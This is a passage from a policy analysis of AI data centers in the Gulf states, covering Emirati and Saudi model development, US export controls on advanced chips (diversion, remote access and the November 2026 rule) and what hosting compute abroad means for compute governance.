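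The institute has since concentrated on smaller models. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests a way to make models answer faster on two of them, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both belong to the Falcon-H1 family, in which every layer combines two mechanisms for using earlier text, while most models have one. Emirati researchers are evidently making their own design choices, at a scale where mistakes waste few resources.

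Abu Dhabi's other model family, K2, comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its releases over the past year have become steadily more ambitious:

- *K2-Think* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters, released in September 2025. The team started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further to reason through problems, which is adaptation, level three.
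- *K2-V2* (2025) followed in December. The team trained this model from scratch, with 70 billion parameters, and it came close to Qwen3-235B, a much larger Alibaba model from the previous spring.
- K2 Horizon, released in September 2026, is a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest scored 47 on an intelligence index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

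That is rapid progress, but K2 Horizon is not at the frontier. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best models with public weights are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months, so K2 Horizon is probably at least that far behind.

The big Gulf data centers probably had little to do with K2-V2. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, about 800 chips could do the job in three months, and 35,000 could do it in two days. This estimate leaves out experiments, failed attempts and the later stages of training, which can take more computing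 power than the main run. Still, the team needed far fewer chips than Washington had approved for G42, and K2-V2 came out five months before the Emirati ambassador confirmed that a first batch had arrived.

The K2 Horizon team may have used some of the new chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, notes that the day after the release, the university had still not published the training data it had promised, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how the team built K2 Horizon.

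Saudi Arabia's main model is ALLaM, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority developed for Arabic. Humain adopted the 34-billion-parameter version for its chatbot, Humain Chat. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested the chatbot with 23 prompts, each run five times, covering five Arabic dialects, arithmetic, reasoning and safety. Three American models graded the 115 answers, and Nacar concluded that ALLaM was ready for practical use. That is good evidence that it serves Saudi users well, but 23 prompts are too few to compare it with the best models, and AI graders may miss mistakes in dialect.

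### A turn toward applications

Most new Gulf deals appear to be for applying existing AI, according to Just Security. Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses, and G42 is developing banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models. The UAE's minister for AI said his country was expanding at a measured pace and not building "blindly" ahead of demand. OpenAI has also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

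Just Security suggests that the shift to applications may reflect the region's trouble getting advanced AI. Delays in chip approvals support that explanation. But applications also make economic sense for countries with few researchers, since a bank can profit from a good model regardless of who trained it. The shift isn't complete either, since K2 Horizon came out two months after the article.

### Where does the talent come from?

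Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. The figure was more than 50 percent in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, nearly 70 percent in the United States and over 90 percent in Israel.

A low percentage doesn't mean the UAE's researchers are weak. The country may have attracted better people than it could have trained, and a young university needs time to produce graduates. But people who came for a job can leave for another, and Just Security expects the war to make it harder to attract and keep them. Saudi Arabia's higher percentage also doesn't mean it has more AI researchers in total than the UAE.

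Some of the skill behind the Emirati models may be outside the UAE. The university's Institute of Foundation Models, which built K2, works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, as Cornelißen notes. The offices abroad give the institute access to people who wouldn't move to the Gulf. But they also make an Emirati model weaker evidence of local skill than a Taiwanese chip was, because Taiwan brought its RCA-trained engineers home.

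### Where the arms comparison fails

A country can use the same chips to run a model, adapt it, or train a new one, even if its engineers don't understand the chips. A fighter jet is also useful to a country whose engineers don't understand it, but it can't help them develop a better jet. In this respect chips are more like machine tools than weapons. India's aircraft engineers didn't know the reasons for the sellers' design choices, but the K2 team didn't need to know the reasons for Nvidia's. It needed the chips, software to run them, and training methods that other laboratories had published.

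Soviet bomb designers needed four years to turn a detailed description into a bomb, but stolen model weights could run on the day they arrived, given suitable software. A trillion weights take about 1,000 gigabytes. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so four chips could hold the model, and eight would leave room for the working data it needs as it runs. A company with 35,000 chips could run more than 4,000 copies at once, each serving many users. Running a leading model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a site with 7 percent of New Carlisle's power could run a stolen model at scale.

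The host can get a good model without stealing weights, because Chinese companies publish theirs. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes these models as a way for Gulf states to get AI without geopolitical entanglements. If a model some months behind the leaders is close enough to count as frontier, a local company running one at scale on its own chips already has frontier capability. Arms offsets rarely gave a buyer anything comparable so quickly. But the host got this capability by buying chips and downloading a model, and it will fall behind if developers stop publishing and it can't train its own.

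AI may also do some of the work that a host country lacks engineers to do. Leading models can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A small team in Doha could ask a model why a training run had slowed down, when it once would have needed a colleague who had seen the fault before. In the arms cases, buyers that already employed experienced engineers usually learned the most. If AI can replace some of that experience, the expertise a country starts with will matter less than it did for India or Malaysia.

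This argument has two problems. American laboratories use the same tools and have more chips for experiments, so a team in Doha could become much more productive and still not catch up. The best AI models are also closed services, which the developer or the US government could cut off. A host would be safer with a published model running on its own chips, but that model would probably be worse at engineering.

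### Where the arms comparison holds

Ross's point that a country can replace its dependence on foreign arms with dependence on foreign technology applies to chips too. Chipmakers also supply replacements, software updates and the next generation of chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information on the hardware.

Suppose Washington cut off all sales and support to a country with 100,000 chips, and 5 percent of the working chips failed each year (an invented rate). After three years, about 86,000 would still work, and the country could continue to run its models. But if the world's largest AI data center kept doubling in size every seven months, it would be about 35 times as large by then, and even at half that pace it would be six times as large. The embargo would therefore hurt most by denying the country newer chips, which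 would leave it far behind in training new models.

AI research also still depends on the skill of the people doing it. The K2-V2 team had planned to reduce the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, gradually to zero. During the main run, the team noticed that progress had stalled once the rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, so it held the rate at a low constant value instead. The American warhead workers relied on similar judgment, but the K2 team published what it learned, so the next team can read about it. Leading companies publish much less about their training, and *K2-V2* describes their development details as increasingly like "black boxes."

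The conditions that helped arms buyers learn also suggest how a country might gain from hosting data centers. Few local engineers work on the difficult problems alongside an American operator's staff unless the contract requires it. Humain's engineers do more of that work themselves. The K2 team has had advantages that offset projects often lacked, including prior research experience, full rights to modify its own models, and a new project after each one. These advantages came from a state-funded university, not from the terms of a chip deal.

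## Can localized compute get around export controls on China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company might still benefit from them in a third country. A company that runs its own data center there decides who uses the chips, and it could rent them to Chinese customers over the internet (remote access). Someone could also move chips from an approved site to an unapproved user (diversion). Or someone could copy model weights or chip designs from a site abroad, in which case the Chinese company would not need those particular chips.

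Diversion has been illegal throughout. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and an American control on exporting model weights never took effect.

### Diversion

There is no official count of the chips that have reached China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Data from the research company SemiAnalysis indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is about 750,000 chips, or more than 20 times what Washington approved for G42 in 2025. The two estimates cover different periods, and because smuggling is secret, either could be far off.

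The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center business that buys from Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American policymakers are also looking into whether the executive had ties to the Chinese government. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, as many as Washington has approved for Qatar through 2028.

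These are press accounts, and it isn't public how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China and how many stayed in data centers elsewhere. This matters legally, because a company could rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers without breaking the rules of the time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November and returned less than two weeks later (NPR, "Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia," November 2026). On December 3 he told the Senate he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony," December 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, "Jensen Huang hearing," December 2026).

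Chinese companies can also get some advanced chips legally. Under a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reviews license applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales will help China develop better models. A count of smuggled chips therefore no longer covers all the advanced chips China has.

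### Remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the hardware never moves. This position caused little trouble when most customers wanted spare capacity for ordinary business software. After 2022, it allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips that American companies could not ship to them.

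The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented early access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. A company that rents chips doesn't have to hide a shipment or find electricity to run them.

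The November rule appears to have disrupted a large amount of AI cloud business. In the less than three weeks after it came out, companies delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of that business, according to SemiAnalysis tracking reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Some of it may resume once operators obtain licenses, and the figure doesn't show how many chips were involved.

### Weights and designs

There is far less evidence about theft from data centers abroad. Critics of the Gulf deals warn that it could happen but cite no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights from a Gulf site. Just Security argues that cyber theft may become harder to prevent because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. CSIS also had doubts about commercial security standards after its visit to the UAE.

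The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because copying a model leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice the theft. A Chinese company could also serve a stolen model widely with only a few thousand smuggled or legally imported chips.

A Chinese firm can also design an AI chip itself and have a factory in another country make it. American rules therefore require chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unvetted designer is a restricted AI chip. The factory needs a license unless it can overcome that presumption. The November rule removes some ways to overcome it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

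### The Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to every country, with easier terms for close allies. Small buyers could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a lighter procedure, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). TPP, or total processing performance, measures chip computing power in US export rules.

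The rule also created the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. That is about 20 times the computation used in the main training run of the Emirati model K2-V2.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Older license requirements still applied to certain groups of countries, including the Gulf states, so G42 and Humain still needed licenses. Malaysia and Singapore were outside those groups, so data centers there could generally buy the same chips without a license.

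The announcement also left it unclear whether Chinese companies still needed a license to install advanced chips abroad. Companies headquartered in China had needed one since November 2023, wherever they installed the chips. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten that part of the regulations, and the government was no longer enforcing the new text. Quartz (2026) gives the example of Chinese AI companies with operations in Malaysia, which may have been able to acquire chips there.

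On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the license requirement for Chinese companies had applied all along. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the loophole to the Commerce Department's 2025 announcement and notes that nobody knows how many chips went through it. The guidance did not make data centers stop using chips they already had, so Chinese subsidiaries could keep running any chips they had bought after the announcement.

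### Conditions on the first Gulf shipments

The Gulf got its chips under stricter terms than Southeast Asia did. The licenses that G42 and Humain received in November 2025 came with security and reporting requirements and, according to Just Security, limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE. US officials had several reasons to be careful, including G42's reported ties to Huawei and intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China.

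License conditions are useful because the government can set them before the chips leave. It can require customer checks and records in exchange for approval, and it can refuse the next application if the buyer has broken its commitments. But conditions cover only chips exported under a license. If the government stops requiring licenses, later shipments come without conditions, although the old conditions may still bind chips already exported.

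### The UAE's new status

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department removed the UAE from two groups of countries that it treats as proliferation risks and placed it in Country Group A:5, alongside traditional US allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires a company in the UAE to get a license for advanced chips unless it is on an approved list, so the change is narrower than the nearly free access analysts described.

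The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other state-owned companies are not on it. The department promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Anyone else can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

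The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise. The two companies are supposed to have become American companies by then, and they must apply again if they haven't. Just Security is right that G42 can buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, but for now it can do so only until April 2027.

A sale is exempt only if everyone who receives and uses the chips is on the list, so G42 could not hand its servers to a Chinese firm. It could probably rent such a firm access to them, since the government had not treated cloud customers as receiving an export. Just Security concluded in July that the change had removed the limits on Chinese remote access in the UAE, which was a fair reading of the law at the time.

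The department justified the change by citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its improving export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The department also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return, and noted financial ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

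Four months later, Washington restricted remote access directly through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to certain companies, but it does not declare that renting out a chip is an export.

1. The restricted customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese.

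2. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that gives such a customer significant computing power. The data center can be anywhere, so one in Ireland falls under the rule just as one in Abu Dhabi does.

3. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The government adds up linked data centers, which are sites on a network that share resources and balance work as a single whole. An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

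4. The rule also applies to later changes. If a data center bought its chips for Emirati banks and then offers them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, it needs a license at that point, even if it was not the original buyer.

5. A data center that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.

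6. Officials will judge applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt.

Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, so a hundred small, unconnected clusters are a poor substitute for one large cluster. Small clusters work much better for running a finished model, since each copy can answer questions on its own. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run their models overseas.

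The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so Amazon could equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could. That favors foreign ownership over the local ownership that many host governments want.

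Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. An American developer needs no special license to install a closed model in a data center abroad, however much computing power went into training it. The government had never enforced the control, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it cannot now make security requirements for the weights a condition of such a license.

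### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the result varies with the length of the operation, the highest one counts. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 60,000.

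| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 575 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 |

The figures for the H200 and the MI325X come from the makers' published speeds and are consistent with the government's January rule, which lists both as examples of chips under 21,000 TPP. It would take more than 571 chips under that limit to reach the threshold. Two hundred GB300s fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and use about 0.4 megawatts.

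A cluster at the threshold is far too small to train a leading model. Running at a third of their top 16-bit speed, 200 GB300s would take about a year to repeat K2-V2's main training run. They would need 19 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A Chinese company renting 760 H200s would need less time, about 13 years, because TPP gives newer chips extra weight for their speed at 4-bit operations, which are less useful for training.

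The same 200 chips could run about 25 copies of a trillion-weight model, at eight chips a copy, or adapt a published model. The limit therefore mainly restricts training, though a company trying to serve hundreds of millions of users would soon exceed it too.

### What the November rule changes in the Gulf

The UAE's July exemption does not override the export regulations on who uses a product and how, which include the new limit on remote access. G42 can still buy chips without a license, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That threshold equals 200 GB300s, or about 0.6 percent of the 35,000 G42 could buy under its first approval.

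Analyses from the summer are therefore out of date on the main point, since Chinese remote access in the UAE is now restricted. The new limit also covers a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi or a G42 data center in France, which the old conditions did not. The table shows who still needs permission to get the chips.

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | License needed to receive them? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
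| G42 and Core42 in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| The eight approved American companies in the UAE | No |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar | Yes |
| American companies in the five added countries | No, but the exporter must meet reporting requirements |
| Other companies in the five added countries | Yes |
| Companies with headquarters in China, in any country | Yes |

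The rule doesn't restore everything Washington gave up in July. The government no longer reviews G42's purchases in advance, and G42 has no license application at stake if it keeps poor records. Chinese companies can rent below the threshold, and a customer that hides its Chinese ownership could rent more if the operator doesn't discover it. Humain and Qai, by contrast, need a license for every shipment, so the Commerce Department can ask them about their customers each time.

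### Can Washington enforce it?

Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must do much of the checking themselves, including investigating whether their customers have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule depends on what they know, but in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a company can't protect itself by not asking.

Chip rentals are harder to police than chip shipments. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but counting the chips in a data center doesn't show who has used them. The tracking system that G42 is testing could provide that information, but the November rule doesn't require anything like it. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the effectiveness of cloud controls would depend on how widely they apply and how robust their technical enforcement is. The November rule applies widely, but its technical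 enforcement is weak.

The main threat to an operator that keeps serving Chinese companies without a license is that it may not be able to buy more American chips, and chips go out of date within a few years. That should work well against a company that plans to grow, but much less well against one that has all the chips it wants and expects to close in two years. The department would also have to find out about the violation first. It is threatening governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

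Officials say the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipments, but critics have questioned how Washington produced it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau now has to interpret and enforce a rule that other officials drafted.

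The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's assertions about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could now worry about penalties for business they believed the government allowed. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government would treat them as linked. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and the threshold is an obvious point to challenge.

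Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. This could be important for chips in the United States. The November rule applies when chips are exported or move within or between foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that an American company buys and rents out at home. Industry groups and foreign governments oppose such a broad power, according to Carnegie. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, thinks such laws would probably hold back foreign adversaries but expects them to slow American innovation too.

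The early effects suggest that many companies are taking the rule seriously before anyone has been punished under it. Besides the $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled business, Chinese developers face a "dire future," according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing would have had less reason to object if its companies could easily avoid the rule, although it might have protested anyway just before a summit with President Trump.

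### Localization or loose licensing?

For chips, loose licensing looks like a bigger weakness than localization clauses. iFlyTek rented American chips years before the Gulf deals, and nothing public suggests that Megaspeed, a private business in Singapore, got its chips through a localization clause. The Gulf states had asked most openly for chips on their own soil, but buyers there needed licenses with security conditions between May 2025 and July 2026. Data centers in Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no license until November 2026, and suspicions of evasion have centered on Southeast Asia.

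This comparison is limited because the Gulf had received few chips that could be diverted or rented out. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July. Southeast Asia also has long-standing business ties with China and many more data center companies, and it might have had problems under stricter licensing too.

A large national site has some advantages for an exporter. Its owner is easy to identify, it is visible in satellite images, and the host government has a relationship with Washington to protect. Thirty-five thousand chips in one building are also easier to count than the same number spread over fifty resellers. A local operator's choice of customers matters, but American operators abroad also have a commercial reason to accept Chinese customers, and until November the law generally allowed them to.

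Localization can still loosen licensing indirectly. The UAE offered investment, land, electricity and wartime support, and Washington then dropped the license requirement for the companies that the UAE most wanted to supply. Unlike an arms buyer, who bargains for extra work or technology, a chip buyer with enough to offer can bargain over the controls themselves. Other Gulf states will probably ask for the same treatment, as Just Security expects. If they get it, the Commerce Department will no longer be able to set conditions before every shipment there and will have to rely on the November rule alone.

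For model weights, location is itself a risk. A developer that puts a closed model in a foreign data center exposes it to the site's staff and to a government with power over the building, regardless of who the customers are. The US government could use the limits on chips to restrict who rents the site, but it has repealed the one export control written for weights. That leaves developers such as OpenAI to decide which models are safe to install in Abu Dhabi.

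## Do data centers abroad weaken compute governance?

The US government has aimed its chip controls mainly at China. Some researchers want governments to use chips for a broader purpose, which is to make sure that anyone who trains a very powerful AI model, including an American company, does so safely. They call this compute governance, which means controlling or monitoring computing power to influence who can build powerful AI and how they build it.

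*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made a detailed case for governing AI through computing power. A model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are published, but a chip is a physical object, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Developers also kept needing more chips, because the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

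The group argued that governments can control chips because large data centers are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips are easy to count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Moving a data center to another country affects each of these advantages differently.

### Seeing the building and seeing the work

A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling. The US government can use satellite images and construction records to find a site that size in Abu Dhabi about as easily as one in Ohio. But the images don't show which model the chips are training. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding this out requires the owner to monitor its own computers and report what they do.

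The US government can order an American company to report on a data center it operates in any country. To get the same reports from a local company, it needs a contract or a license condition, and its inspectors need the host government's permission to enter. Qatar has accepted continuing checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security, while G42 can now buy chips without applying for a license. Companies that build abroad aren't avoiding a strict rule at home, though. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

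### Who can switch it off?

A company that holds a chip can always disconnect it from the network or the power supply. If OpenAI runs a site in Abu Dhabi, the US government can order OpenAI to stop a training run, and the Emirati government can cut the electricity. If G42 runs the site, the US government has no direct way to stop a training run.

When the two governments disagree, the host's courts and police are closer to the data center, and governments are reluctant to give up that authority. In May 2026 the head of a Philippine development agency said that the United States had asked for American law to apply in a planned AI industrial zone and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the project, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

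Sastry and colleagues describe chips that could be restricted remotely and chips that would start a large training run only if several parties consented. Either would make a data center's location matter less, but some of the group's ideas still needed basic research in 2024, and its members disagreed about which were desirable. A host government would also have good reason to refuse chips that the U.S. government could switch off.

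### Counting the chips

Export licenses create a record of each shipment, so Washington will know roughly how many chips Qai has. It has less information about G42's purchases since it dropped the license requirement for them. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, which would fill the gap if every host country took part.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of chips an owner reports. Thirty-five thousand Blackwell chips need about 100 megawatts, so an owner that reported 35,000 chips at a site drawing 300 megawatts would need to explain the difference. The check wouldn't catch a few thousand missing chips, because cooling and other equipment also use varying amounts of power.

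### How many governments would have to agree?

Moving data centers doesn't change who makes the chips. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. So a few governments can control the supply of new chips. An agreement to limit training is harder, because it has to include every government whose companies already have enough chips to break it.

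The number depends on the limit. The table shows how long a training run would take on all of an owner's GB300 chips, running at a third of their top speed. These rough calculations leave out failures and experiments.

| Size of training run | 35,000 chips (G42's or Humain's 2025 approval) | 100,000 chips (Qai's approval) | 300,000 chips (all of Qatar's approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 40 days | 14 days | 5 days |
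| 10²⁷ operations | 13 months | 4.6 months | 46 days |
| 10²⁸ operations | 11 years | 3.8 years | 15 months |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations on training a model would work only if the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar joined, because a company in any of them could exceed it within weeks using chips that Washington has already approved. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights at that level. A limit of 10²⁸ could work without those countries for now. But training methods are improving, so the same computing power produces more capable models. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger would therefore have to fall over time, and more countries would have to join.

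The effect on governance also depends on ownership. The United States could impose rules on OpenAI's operations in Abu Dhabi without the UAE signing an agreement, as long as the UAE didn't interfere. If a local company runs the site, negotiations also have to include the host government.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, is the nearest thing to a club of the countries involved. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members. The UAE and Qatar have signed its declaration, but Saudi Arabia hasn't. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to a rival group, the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

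Pax Silica members promise to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern," as quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel, the UAE and Qatar, went a little further with the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that this declaration sets out a shared understanding of which technologies need protection and proposes five working groups, on subjects such as policy and supply chains. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, a criticism Bean reports, and the initiative's stated aims don't include limiting or inspecting training. The initiative might still be a useful place to start talks, since its members already meet.

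### Does selling chips tie the buyer to America?

Supporters of the Gulf deals expect other countries to build data centers whatever Washington does, and would rather they used American technology. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the policy "compute diplomacy." On this view, the United States and China are in a long contest over total computing power, and the United States can build more of it than China only by working with partners. The terms that Gulf buyers accept could become a template for deals in East Africa and South Asia before countries there turn to Chinese suppliers. In 2024, the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that an overprotective policy might drive Gulf countries to the markets of America's adversaries.

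The best evidence for this view is what G42 did to get its first chips. It sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies. One of its representatives told CSIS that it had also scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed.

There are reasons to discount this. Another G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost most of its value. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese investments went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the national security adviser who chairs G42. The state telecom company e&, which owned 40 percent of G42's data center subsidiary as of 2021, kept working with Huawei. Beijing didn't publicly complain about any of it, and CSIS thought the silence might point to a quiet understanding with the UAE.

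G42 also made these changes while it still needed licenses, so they are good evidence that a buyer will give up Chinese suppliers to get a license, but weaker evidence that it will avoid those suppliers once it has the chips.

### Spare parts and newer chips

After a sale, the seller has influence only while the buyer still needs something from the seller. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and then lost American support. It kept some of them flying for more than forty years by stripping others for parts, copying parts and smuggling them in. A shortage of parts can ground an air force's jets within months, but a determined owner can gradually work around it. Turkey likewise replaced the Canadian cameras on its drones.

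A data center needs fewer parts to keep running. When one chip fails, the others keep working, and an installed model gives the same answers as before. An owner cut off from suppliers mainly loses access to better chips, and Soliman notes that a chip is at its peak only briefly before the next generation arrives. If Washington stopped all sales, a host with 20 percent of the computing power of the world's largest site would fall to about 6 percent after one year and under 2 percent after two, assuming as before that 5 percent of its chips fail each year and the largest site doubles every seven months.

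Software also makes it harder for a buyer to switch chipmakers. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips would have to adapt them to run on Huawei's. That work is getting easier as AI models become better at programming.

The times in the table are rough judgments.

| What the supplier withholds | When the buyer feels it | How the buyer can get free |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts for a fighter | Within months | Salvage, copy or smuggle parts, over several years |
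| A newer fighter | After ten years or more | Buy from another country |
| A closed AI model that the developer runs | The same day | Switch to another model, within days or weeks |
| Software updates for chips | After some months, mainly with new kinds of model | Hire programmers to do the work |
| Newer chips | After a year or so for training leading models; after several years for running old ones | Buy another maker's chips, if good ones exist |

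A country that buys a fighter jet may depend on the seller for thirty years, whereas a country that buys chips has to replace them after perhaps five and can choose a different supplier then. The United States can therefore use chip sales to quickly influence anyone trying to train leading models, but only while American chips are clearly better than the alternatives. Supporters of compute diplomacy are right that this gives Washington influence over ambitious buyers, but it gives much less over a buyer that is content to run last year's model.

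### Did Washington give control away?

In Just Security, Winter-Levy, Leber and Phillips-Robins argue that control over compute may prove to be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that Washington has given it away for little in return.

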